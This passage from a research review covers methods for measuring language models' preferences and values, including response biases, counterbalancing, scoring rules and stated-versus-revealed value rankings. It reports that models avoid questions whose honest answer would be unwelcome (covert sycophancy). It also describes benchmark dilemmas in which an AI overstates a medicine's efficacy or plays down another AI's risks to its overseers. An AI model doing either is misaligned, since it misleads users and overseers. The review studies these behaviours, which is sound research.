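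A stricter test would train a classifier to identify each model from its essays, then test it on the same models' answers to the three questions. The nearest published result is in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), where a classifier identified which of 16 models had written a text 49.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. It identified the model family 80.4% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing the largest family. This was a weaker test because the classifier was trained and tested on texts written to the same 36 openings. The classifier also used embeddings, which mix style with subject matter.

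### What models write about when the topic is open

Two studies with similar prompts found that models often write lyrical or contemplative essays when they can write about anything. Tenner and Tenner found that 18 of their 26 models produced lyrical personal essays that shared many features, such as openings like "There is a particular kind of", late-afternoon light and references to the poet Mary Oliver. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the labelling model classified 336 of 400 free essays (84%) as contemplative. Memory was the most common theme, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28. The agreement is useful because the studies used different labelling procedures, though they tested several of the same models.

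The habit seems to be recent. Tenner and Tenner scored each model by counting typical features of these essays. Four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o scored between 3 and 8, while GPT-4.1 scored 80 and GPT-5.4 scored 124. Scores for models from four other developers also rose between 2024 and 2025.

The results change when the chat template is missing. Kwon and Zou gave 16 open-weight models one of 36 short openings, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and nothing else, and the models continued the text. Each model produced 16,000 samples, 256,000 in total, and another model labelled each sample with a category and a subcategory.

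The model families wrote about clearly different subjects. Programming made up 27.1% of the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and mathematics another 24.6%. Meta's Llama models produced more literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of cases, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The labeller was a GPT-OSS model, so the researchers had two other models relabel about an eighth of the samples. Each pair of labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of these samples, and under all three sets of labels, mathematics and programming together made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output.

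When Kwon and Zou restored the template, the models often treated the opening as an unclear request. Given "Let's think step by step.", they tended to ask what the user would like to think through. Kwon and Zou also had 14 models write metaphors about time with and without the template. Most replies with the template fell into the familiar clusters, while those without it spread out and included comparisons of time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Changing the markup alone altered the result, though the evidence is a plot of embeddings rather than a count of themes, and embeddings can spread out much more than the ideas do, as the poet prompt in the previous section showed.

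It is therefore unclear what "the model's favourite subjects" would refer to. Text written without the template probably reflects what the network learned to continue, which may be why Qwen writes exam questions, while text written with it reflects the assistant that later training produced. Both are tendencies of the same network, but there is no reason to expect their themes to match. The themes also do not show what a model is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than any other family, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse on legal tests.

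Even openings with no topic can suggest a genre. "This article presents," reads like the start of a research abstract, and openings of this kind led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more mathematics and programming. To test how much the exact wording matters within a genre, Kwon and Zou repeatedly split the openings into two halves with the same mix of styles. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the halves was small, between 0.053 and 0.075 depending on the family. The two sizes of GPT-OSS differ by about 0.06, so using a different set of openings changes the subjects about as much as switching between those two models.

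What models do with free time also depends on the tools they have. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models wrote similar essays but did different things in sessions with a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Very few of the essays' abstract themes came up in the sessions. But the prompts differed slightly, and different models labelled the essays and the sessions. The study also compares models with one another in each setting and does not compare each model's essays with its own sessions.

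An experiment with fewer tools had different results. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each without giving them a task. The models had a memory store and could message the operator, but they could not access the web or run code. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all three runs. In one run, o3 designed an algorithm based on ant colonies and wrote code for it. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature every time. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alternated between such philosophy and experiments on themselves, while Grok 4 did something different in each run.

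Three runs per model are too few to estimate how stable these patterns are, and the models ran with little or no randomness, which makes repetition more likely. The prompt also told each model that it was an autonomous agent that "exists in cycles", which encourages reflection on its own nature. The difference between Opus 4.1's philosophy and Opus 4.6's fractals could come from the model version, the prompt or the presence of a working terminal.

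### From free essays to chosen tasks

*AI Revealed Preferences* also connects free writing to choices. In three experiments, models chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one they chose. The researchers count these choices as revealed preferences because the models had to act on them, although others use the term more broadly. For two of the experiments, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one option is chosen over the other, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A separate term accounts for any tendency to pick the first or second option, which was large in several of the language models.

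One experiment let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, like sorting words alphabetically, than for creative tasks of similar length, like writing crossword clues. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, with a correlation of .83 among nine models that always reason before answering and a less certain .58 among nine that do not.

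Another experiment used 180 work tasks from nine industry sectors. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told this before they chose. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest, and those from real estate ranked lowest. The models agreed only moderately on the ranking of the sectors, with a median correlation of .53 between pairs of models.

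The remaining experiment, which is the most relevant to themes, used 180 questions that people had asked on Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. The researchers added a tenth category of 20 "leisure" questions. For each one, a language model read one of the free essays and wrote a casual question that might have prompted it. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special. Each model then made 900 choices between questions from different categories and answered the ones it chose.

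Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all others, often by hundreds of points. Explaining a concept and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. Models therefore tend to choose the same subjects they produce when writing freely. The essays and choices agree much more closely than the essays and direct questions that Tenner and Tenner compared, even though picking one of two questions is quite unlike writing an essay. One likely reason is that essays and choices both concern what to write about, whereas a question about values does not.

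However, the preference has other possible explanations. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, so models may favour text written by models. The prompt specified messy, casual wording, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The leisure questions also tend to be abstract and open-ended, like the concept explanations that ranked next, so the models may favour that kind of question whatever its subject. Having a model rewrite the human questions in all nine categories would separate these explanations.

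The leisure questions also came from all the models' essays pooled together, so the result shows that models in general prefer the subjects that models in general write about, not that any particular model prefers its own. To test whether a model prefers its own subjects, it would have to choose between questions based on its own essays and questions based on another model's. The difference might be small because the essays are so similar.

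Choices can also reveal tendencies that a list of themes would miss. Using a larger set of 514 questions, the researchers estimated how features of a question affected the models' choices. Models avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome, by an average of 310 points. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the awkward answer instead of flattering the user. The labels for this feature were fairly subjective, but the aversion appeared in all 20 models. Because it depends on how the person asking might feel, it could apply to questions on any subject, and it would have little chance to appear in free writing, where nobody is asking.

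Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested the same link using topics the models chose themselves. They invited several of Anthropic's models to talk about anything they liked, and also asked them, in two slightly different wordings, what they would most like to talk about. They ran each of the three prompts 100 times and took its two leading themes. Because some themes overlapped, the six usually came down to four. That total doesn't show whether free talk agreed with the direct questions, because it would also be four if the two direct questions shared both themes and free talk produced two different ones.

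The models then explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The contents switched rooms between sessions, so a preference for a particular room could not be mistaken for an interest in a topic. Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between what models said they liked and what they did, though these were clearer in some models and conditions than in others. A model could prefer its favourite topics to criticism and repetitive tasks without liking them much, so the coding room offers the more demanding comparison. Adding a room with another model's favourite topics would show whether the choices reflect individual or shared interests.

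### Choosing the parts of a story

In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six models a shuffled list of 200 possible story ingredients, covering events, style, characters and setting. Each model had to choose the 20 most useful for planning one story and justify each choice. The instructions described a writer in basic terms, stressed quality, or stressed creativity, and each model did the task 160 times under each instruction.

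The researchers measured the consistency of two selections by dividing the number of ingredients in both by the number in either. Identical selections score 1, and random ones would score about 0.05.

| Model | Basic | Quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
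| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Under the basic instruction, two of GPT-5's selections typically shared about nine of their 20 ingredients. Two of Qwen-Max's selections typically shared about three, compared with two expected by chance. Qwen-Max therefore has hardly any stable preferences on this task, so comparing its selections with the themes of its stories would mostly measure noise.

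Jung, Choi and colleagues conclude that models usually differ more from one another than a single model does between instructions, with GPT-5 as a partial exception. In their figures, GPT-4.1 is a larger exception, as its consistency nearly doubled when the instruction stressed creativity. The ranking of the models was almost the same under the basic and quality instructions (a rank correlation of .94), but only loosely related under the basic and creativity instructions (.49). These correlations are rough because they cover only six models, but how strongly a model sticks to its favourites appears to depend on the instruction as well as on the model.

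Similar scores also don't guarantee similar stories. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally consistent under the basic instruction but favoured different ingredients. In a further test, GPT-5 planned stories as a hopeful writer and as a cynical one. Its consistency and the variety of its choices were nearly the same in both roles, but it chose very different ingredients.

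## How the answer format shapes the result

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" may disapprove, or it may tend to avoid the word "yes" or the first option in the prompt, which is often "yes". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences by asking ten recent models about moral dilemmas in two wordings (approve or oppose) and two option orders. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other.

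With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to do this. When the prompt listed "yes" before "no", the model was 91 percentage points less likely to back a course of action if backing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". Huang's figures imply that the gap was 49 points when the prompt listed "no" first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the effect of the answer word, and half the difference between them, 21 points, is the effect of its position.

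Huang then replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of only 8 points in the ordinary yes/no format, but with labels it had a 42-point preference for whichever option affirmed the question. Huang concludes that some models favour affirmation itself, a preference that swapping words and positions cannot reveal. The labels themselves may instead create the preference, since it did not show in the yes/no answers. Similar results with other labels, such as 1 and 2, don't decide between the two explanations.

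The answer format mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. A model that clearly favoured one course of action usually chose it in every format. A small format effect can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that few of the questions left it nearly undecided. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet its answers hardly changed between formats, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small overall effect is little evidence of robustness.

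### Labels, order and the word "no"

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models tended to choose the option labelled A, even when it was not listed first. Once the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models (those without later training as assistants) chose all answers about equally often, whatever the question. As a result, the models seemed to best represent the groups of people whose answers were spread most evenly.

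Models differ in which answer letter they choose most often. Didenko and colleagues cite a test on 1,000 questions balanced across four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. A fixed option order therefore raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

Wording can have a similar effect. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a bias called acquiescence. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found no consistent equivalent in language models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 leaned slightly towards agreement, while the 13-billion-parameter version leaned more strongly towards disagreement.

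Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models classify passages from legal documents in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other prompts asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the first option was right. Braun concludes that, in English, models are biased towards answering "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

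The published counts better fit a shift towards rejecting the statement, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no". Llama 3.1 8B rejected the first option 479 times in the neutral version, 1,115 times by answering "no" to the agreement question, and 2,004 times by answering "yes" to the disagreement question. All five models shifted this way in English. A model that answered the two opposite questions consistently would say "no" half the time, and these models said it between 35% and 51% of the time. Braun's comparison obscures the shift because it matches "no" answers to the disagreement question, which accept the first option, with the neutral count for the second option. Part of the shift may also come from the neutral version, which always listed the same option first.

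Newer models seem biased toward answering "no" to moral questions. Huang and colleagues asked eight models about short moral stories in six languages, sometimes asking whether an act was wrong and sometimes whether it was right. All 48 combinations of model and language showed the bias. On average, models gave a particular judgment 22 percentage points less often when it required a "yes" than when it required a "no".

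### Separating a trait from a response bias

Opposite wordings can also separate a trait from a response bias on a rating scale, where the bias is a tendency to favour one end whatever the item says. A questionnaire about caution might include the forward item "I avoid unnecessary risks", where a high answer means more caution, and the reversed item "I enjoy taking chances", where it means less. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as

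response = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The bias moves every answer in the same direction, while the trait moves answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, this leaves

forward mean = trait + bias

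reversed mean = 6 − trait + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding the two removes the trait. Rearranging gives

trait = 3 + (forward mean − reversed mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reversed mean) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reversed ones. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, which matches the reversed mean only by coincidence, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is slightly cautious and also tends to pick high numbers.

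Researchers normally recode reversed items by subtracting the answer from 6, so that a high score always means more of the trait. If a share p of the items is reversed, the average score after recoding is trait + (1 − 2p) × bias, where bias is how much higher the model answers regardless of what the item says. The same model therefore gets very different caution scores when the share of reversed items changes.

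| Items in the questionnaire | Caution score |
|---|---|
| Forward only | 4.2 |
| One in five reversed | 3.9 |
| Half reversed | 3.4 |
| Reversed only | 2.6 |

The model looks very cautious when scored on forward items alone and somewhat reckless when scored on reversed items alone. Only the balanced questionnaire recovers the trait score of 3.4, because the bias cancels out between the two kinds of items.

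By the same reasoning, the correlation between forward and reversed means across models shows whether the models differ mainly in the trait or in bias. The correlation is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because models with high forward means will have low reversed means, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. When trait and bias are independent and there is little noise, bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variation between models.

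### How much of the variation is bias

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 models and 20,993 people, using a personality inventory with a nearly even mix of forward and reversed items. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, which means bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the models' range only to about 78% to 87%.

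These percentages describe how models differ, not how strong any one model's traits are. If every model were equally conscientious, all the variation would come from bias, even though the conscientiousness was real. However, the models' estimated traits were mostly near the middle of the scale, so there was little sign of strong shared traits.

Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. The researchers compared 29 instruments, including personality scales, risk questionnaires and gambling tasks. In a gambling task, a reversed item is a problem in which the risky option has the other label. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero. Across all 29 instruments, the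 average correlation fell as the share of reversed items rose (r = −.95), and this relation was much weaker among people (r = −.41).

The model of response bias predicts that, after recoding, the bias raises scores on forward items and lowers them on reversed ones. This makes items with the same keying correlate positively and items with opposite keying correlate negatively, so the correlations roughly cancel in a balanced questionnaire. High reliability on a one-sided questionnaire may therefore show only that a language model's bias is consistent.

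The pattern held in ten prompting conditions, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. In some conditions the models saw their earlier answers, in some the researchers used answer probabilities instead of generated text, and in some the researchers reversed the whole scale. Leaving out reversed items that contained a negation hardly changed the results for personality, so difficulty with negation did not explain the pattern either.

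The finding is strongest for open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which made up 46 of the 56 models. Among these, bias declined only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant. The ten proprietary models had less bias: about as much as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate separately how much of their variation comes from bias, and the researchers tested them in only one of the ten prompting conditions.

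Most of the answers also came from models running at temperature zero, where a model that gives 4 a slightly higher probability than 3 will almost always answer 4. In a worked example that Didenko and colleagues cite, this effect tripled the variance of an estimate. Meyer and colleagues expect it to have little effect on their results because the differences they found are large. Their evidence covers only personality and risk, and their equation has no term for other response habits, such as favoring the middle or the extremes of a scale.

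Some models favoured high answers and others low ones, and a model's bias was more consistent among questionnaires, or among tasks, than between the two. A single number for each model therefore can't correct the bias, and each instrument needs its own reversed items. An easier alternative might be to reverse the answer scale for half the items and leave their wording alone, but Meyer and colleagues have not tested this.

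Reversed items do not remove the tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model that favors such answers will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", just as a calm model would, so the equation counts this tendency as part of the trait. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) addresses this by pairing statements about different traits that are about equally desirable. The model rates on a seven-point scale which of the two describes it better. This reduced the desirable answering that instructions had induced, but the matching depends on desirability ratings from two language models.

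### When swapping the options hides a bias

Didenko and colleagues note that the equation for reversed items doesn't apply to a choice between two defensible actions, because neither action is the reverse of the other. The usual remedy for such choices is counterbalancing, showing each option in each position equally often. This removes the average effect of position, but it can make a model that ignores the question look undecided.

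Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma from each model. Each option was labeled A in half the prompts and B in the other half. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Since B stood for each option equally often, the model scored 50%, as a model with evenly balanced views would.

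Won and colleagues call a dilemma position-locked if the model's most common letter is the same in both orders of the options. They also scored how decided each model was, from 0 if its choices always split evenly to 1 if it always chose the same option. The three models that seemed least decided, DeepSeek V4 Flash (0.06), Opus 4.8 (0.34) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.48), were also the most locked, on 18, 11 and 9 of the 18 dilemmas respectively. Opus scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it did not lock.

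An undecided model with no letter bias would still, by chance, lock on about six of the 18 dilemmas, favouring the same letter in both orders. Sonnet's nine locks are therefore compatible with real indecision, but the results for Opus and DeepSeek are not. The correlation of −.986 between locking and decidedness across the nine models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a locked dilemma scores near zero for decidedness almost by definition.

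Measuring the same models in other ways provides stronger evidence. Each cell below shows the decidedness score, then the share of locked dilemmas.

| Model | Original client | Direct access, no reasoning | Direct access, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (61%) | 0.66 (39%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (50%) | 0.79 (28%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 (100%) | not available | 0.63 (22%) |

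Locking fell at each step, but reasoning can't explain the whole change. For Opus and Sonnet, decidedness rose when only the client changed and did not rise further with reasoning. Even when it could reason, Opus did so in only 127 of 720 answers. Hidden instructions in the client are a plausible cause. Adding an agent system prompt to the direct version moved choice shares by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet, but did not reproduce the original client's results.

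A study that uses counterbalancing should therefore report results for each order separately, or at least the share of locked dilemmas. Clear disagreements between models are safer to interpret than low decidedness scores, because a locked model scores near 50%, which is too close to the middle to produce a clear disagreement.

Changing the language moved the results by about as much as changing the client. Won and colleagues repeated the test in English with the eight models other than DeepSeek, and the share choosing a given option shifted by about 0.20 per dilemma on average, compared with at most about 0.09 from sampling noise alone. In both languages, Opus was less decided than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and was the least decided of Anthropic's models. This result covers only a few models and does not show that the ranking of all eight stayed the same.

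### Reading the same reply in two ways

The rule for scoring replies can also change the result. On one of the Korean dilemmas, Haiku 4.5 often declined to choose, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The original scoring program accepted any A or B in the text, so it counted 26 of these refusals as choices and made the dilemma appear locked. Under a stricter rule, which counted only replies that began with one of the letters, the dilemma no longer appeared locked. Won and colleagues could correct the error because they had kept the full replies.

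Huang and colleagues tested scoring more systematically in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models about up to 105 moral stories, and varied three things:

- **Question form.** The plain question was "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the negative one was "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". Two other forms offered both terms ("wrong or right?") or ended in "or not?".
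- **Polarity.** Each question also appeared with the opposite term, so that "right" replaced "wrong".
- **Answer constraint.** The model could write a free sentence, begin with a verdict word, begin with "yes" or "no", or give a letter that stood for a complete statement.

A fixed rule and another language model each scored the replies that began with "yes" or "no". The rule used only the first word, while the model used the whole sentence. Because both scored the same replies, any difference between their results had to come from the scoring.

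After plain questions, the two readings produced nearly the same pattern of judgments across stories, with a median correlation of .99. After negative questions, the median correlation was .67. The full sentences still correlated .94 with free sentences about the same stories, so the models had not changed their judgments. The error came from the rule, which assumed that "yes" to "Wasn't it wrong?" always means that the act was wrong.

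People do not use "yes" that consistently either. In Japanese, "yes" to a negative question often confirms the negative, and English speakers can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. The models' usage depended on the exact phrasing as well as the language. In English, the first word of their answers fitted the fixed rule 99% of the time after "Don't you think ...?" but only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree ...?" and similar questions, so no single rule for English would score both correctly.

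Claude Sonnet 5, which read the sentences, was one of the eight models under study. Native speakers labelled 400 replies in four languages and agreed with it on 95.5% of them. Three judges, including Sonnet 5 with more reasoning, also supported its reading in at least 93% of the negative-question replies where the first word and the sentence conflicted. They supported it in only about half of the conflicts on plain questions, but these were rare.

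Except for the first word after a negative question, the formats gave similar results about which acts were wrong. Free sentences and letters, for example, had a median correlation of .92 on plain questions. But a format can measure judgments well and still be poor at distinguishing models. In the matching test described earlier, letter answers produced 39 correct matches out of 48, while free sentences produced only 15, possibly because free sentences gave all-or-nothing scores on 81% of stories, compared with 49% for letters, and so showed fewer small differences between models.

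The result also depends on which replies are scored. About 15% of the free sentences took no side or added conditions, compared with about 1% of the letter answers. Huang and colleagues left these replies out of the judgment scores, so the close agreement between formats applies only when the model takes a side.

### Whether forced choice inflates or deflates values

Researchers disagree about how forcing a model to take a side affects its measured values. In their review of the dispute, Didenko and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues as evidence that forced choice deflates these values, and Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, as evidence that it inflates them. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, argue instead that models are fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open answers.

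Kabir and colleagues' result does not support inflation, because models matched human cultural surveys less closely when they had to choose from a list. A closer match also doesn't mean stronger values, since a model with moderate views would match a country with moderate views. Didenko and colleagues mention better evidence for inflation from an earlier benchmark, CDEval. When GPT-4 could answer some of the benchmark's questions freely, five of its six replies favoured neither side. A forced choice would have recorded a leaning that those five replies did not express. Six replies are too few to show how common this is.

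The evidence for deflation is limited too. Many of the census questions concern facts such as sex or health insurance, which a model doesn't have, so evenly spread answers are unsurprising and are weak evidence about values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys, but models further trained as assistants varied more from question to question than base models did.

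Moore and colleagues' evidence is broader, with 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The models they tested were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. An average over many uncontroversial topics could therefore hide a large effect of format on the controversial ones.

The answer format can inflate or deflate a measured preference, and the two effects have different causes. Suppose that in free answers a model favours one option 45% of the time, the other 15%, and neither 40%. If it has to choose, and the neutral answers divide in the same proportion as the rest, the split becomes 75% to 25%, and the lead grows from 30 points to 50. Suppose another model prefers an option 90% of the time when it responds to the content, but in half the dilemmas it picks the same letter regardless of content. With counterbalancing,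 its answers to those dilemmas split evenly between the options, and its overall score falls to 70%.

How much a forced choice inflates the result depends on how often the model would otherwise decline to choose. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, 97.5% of free-text replies committed to a course of action, so forcing a choice could have changed few of them. The resulting judgments also correlated .87 with the models' ratings of the same options. When Won and colleagues put their dilemmas to Opus 4.8 through direct access, it refused to choose in 74 of 720 replies (about 10%). It never refused through the original client, so that client recorded choices the model would sometimes have declined to make. Allowing a neutral answer can also change how a model's values rank against one another, so a study that forces a choice should include a version with a neutral option and report how often the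 model takes it.

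## Stated values and choices in concrete cases

A researcher can ask a model whether privacy matters more than care. The researcher can also describe a case in which protecting one person's privacy means leaving another without help, and record what the model chooses. Economists call the preferences people report "stated preferences" and the ones their choices imply "revealed preferences". Several studies use these terms to compare the two kinds of answer in language models.

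### Two rankings of sixteen values

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, introduced a comparison that later work has reused. Their framework, LitmusValues, has 16 values, such as truthfulness, care, privacy and creativity, drawn from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. To get a stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the values in every pair, in both orders and five wordings, which makes 1,200 questions. Values chosen more often ranked higher.

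The other ranking comes from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote by expanding short questions about risky behaviour. In one, an AI monitor discovers that another AI is overstating how well an experimental medicine works, but terminally ill children will die without the medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action. If a model chooses to report the truth in this dilemma, truthfulness wins against protection and collaboration. The results across all the dilemmas give each value an Elo rating, which is similar to the Bradley-Terry scores described earlier. A value's rating rises more when it wins against a highly rated value.

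Suppose a model has to rank only four values. Each value then appears in six stated questions per wording.

| Value | Stated wins out of 6 | Stated rank | Rating from dilemmas | Dilemma rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 6 | 1 | 1,040 | 2 | 1 |
| Care | 4 | 2 | 990 | 3 | 1 |
| Creativity | 2 | 3 | 900 | 4 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0 | 4 | 1,070 | 1 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n values and a difference d between the two ranks of each value,

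ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Truthfulness, care and creativity stay in the same order relative to each other, but privacy moves from last to first, which is enough to make the correlation negative.

The measured correlations between stated rankings and rankings in the dilemmas were −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked and first in the dilemmas. That move alone would only lower a perfect correlation to about 0.73, so many other values must have moved too. Sixteen values are too few for a precise estimate. If they are treated as a sample, the 95% interval for Claude's correlation is about −0.70 to 0.21. The two rankings clearly don't agree well, but there is little evidence that they are opposed.

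Part of the disagreement may come from how the dilemmas assign wins. Each action is labelled with a set of values, so a model can't choose one value in the set without the others. In one dilemma, playing down another AI's risks is labelled with care and protection, while reporting them accurately is labelled with protection, professionalism and truthfulness. A model that refuses to deceive its overseers is therefore scored as choosing against care, however much it cares about the patients involved. The first action is also always to do what the question proposes, and the second is not to do it. A habit of answering "no", like the one described in the previous section, would therefore raise the score of every value that usually favors restraint, probably including privacy.

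The ranking also depends on who is affected. Chiu and colleagues calculated separate rankings for cases affecting humans and cases affecting other AI systems, and averaged the differences over ten models. Justice ranked 6.9 places higher when humans were affected, and communication ranked 6.3 places higher when AI systems were. A general question about justice leaves out who is affected, so no single stated ranking could match both.

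Some evidence suggests that the dilemma ratings capture more than how models respond to those particular dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues compared the ratings with scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models can be made to help with misuse such as cybercrime. Across 28 models, a higher rating for privacy was associated with safer behaviour (a correlation of .51), and a higher rating for care with less safe behaviour (−.48). Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, while about one would be expected by chance. The researchers had stated rankings for only two models, so we can't tell whether stated rankings would have predicted HarmBench scores just as well.

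### Measuring a shift in probability

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared probabilities instead of ranks. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, with ten paraphrases of each, and 124 concrete versions. Each question sets two principles against each other, such as paying people by contribution and paying them equally. They measured how often a model's answers favoured each principle, which gave one pair of probabilities for the general question and another for the concrete cases.

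The abstract mentions four models, but the experiment used three, and the paper reports divergences for only two, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it took a neutral position on 84% of the general questions on average, even though the prompts demanded a choice. That left too few stated values to compare with its choices. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, the same model's stated values conflicted with its choices, with a correlation of −0.318 between the two rankings.

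To measure the shift, Gu and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where P holds the probabilities in the concrete cases and Q those for the general question. It is zero if the two are the same and grows as the concrete choices become more surprising to someone who expected them to follow the general answers. In their worked example, a model favours principle A in 9 of 11 general answers but in only 5 of 10 concrete cases. With base-10 logarithms, the divergence is 0.111.

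A rank correlation needs several values and uses only their order. The divergence can be calculated for a single question and reflects how much the strength of a preference changes, but not the direction of the change. If a model favours a principle in 60% of general answers and 95% of concrete cases, the divergence is 0.14. That is larger than in the example above, where the preference disappeared, even though here the preference is stronger in concrete cases. Gu and colleagues define a preference deviation as a switch from one dominant principle to the other, which the divergence doesn't measure.

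The divergence averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. The researchers conclude that context affects GPT-4.1's principles more deeply, but the plain difference in probability was almost the same for both models, at 0.371 and 0.355. Two of the 23 questions account for about 80% of the gap in divergence between the models. The measure becomes very large when a model's concrete choices follow a principle that it never endorsed in general, and would be infinite if the researchers had not added 0.001 to the denominators. If all 11 general answers favour A and two thirds of the concrete choices favour B, the divergence is 1.72 with that constant and 1.06 with 0.01, so the choice of constant can affect the result more than the choice of model.

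Small samples also inflate both measures, since each question has only about five concrete versions on average. If a model were evenly split in both settings, chance alone would still make the two probabilities differ by about 0.2 on average, more than half of the observed difference.

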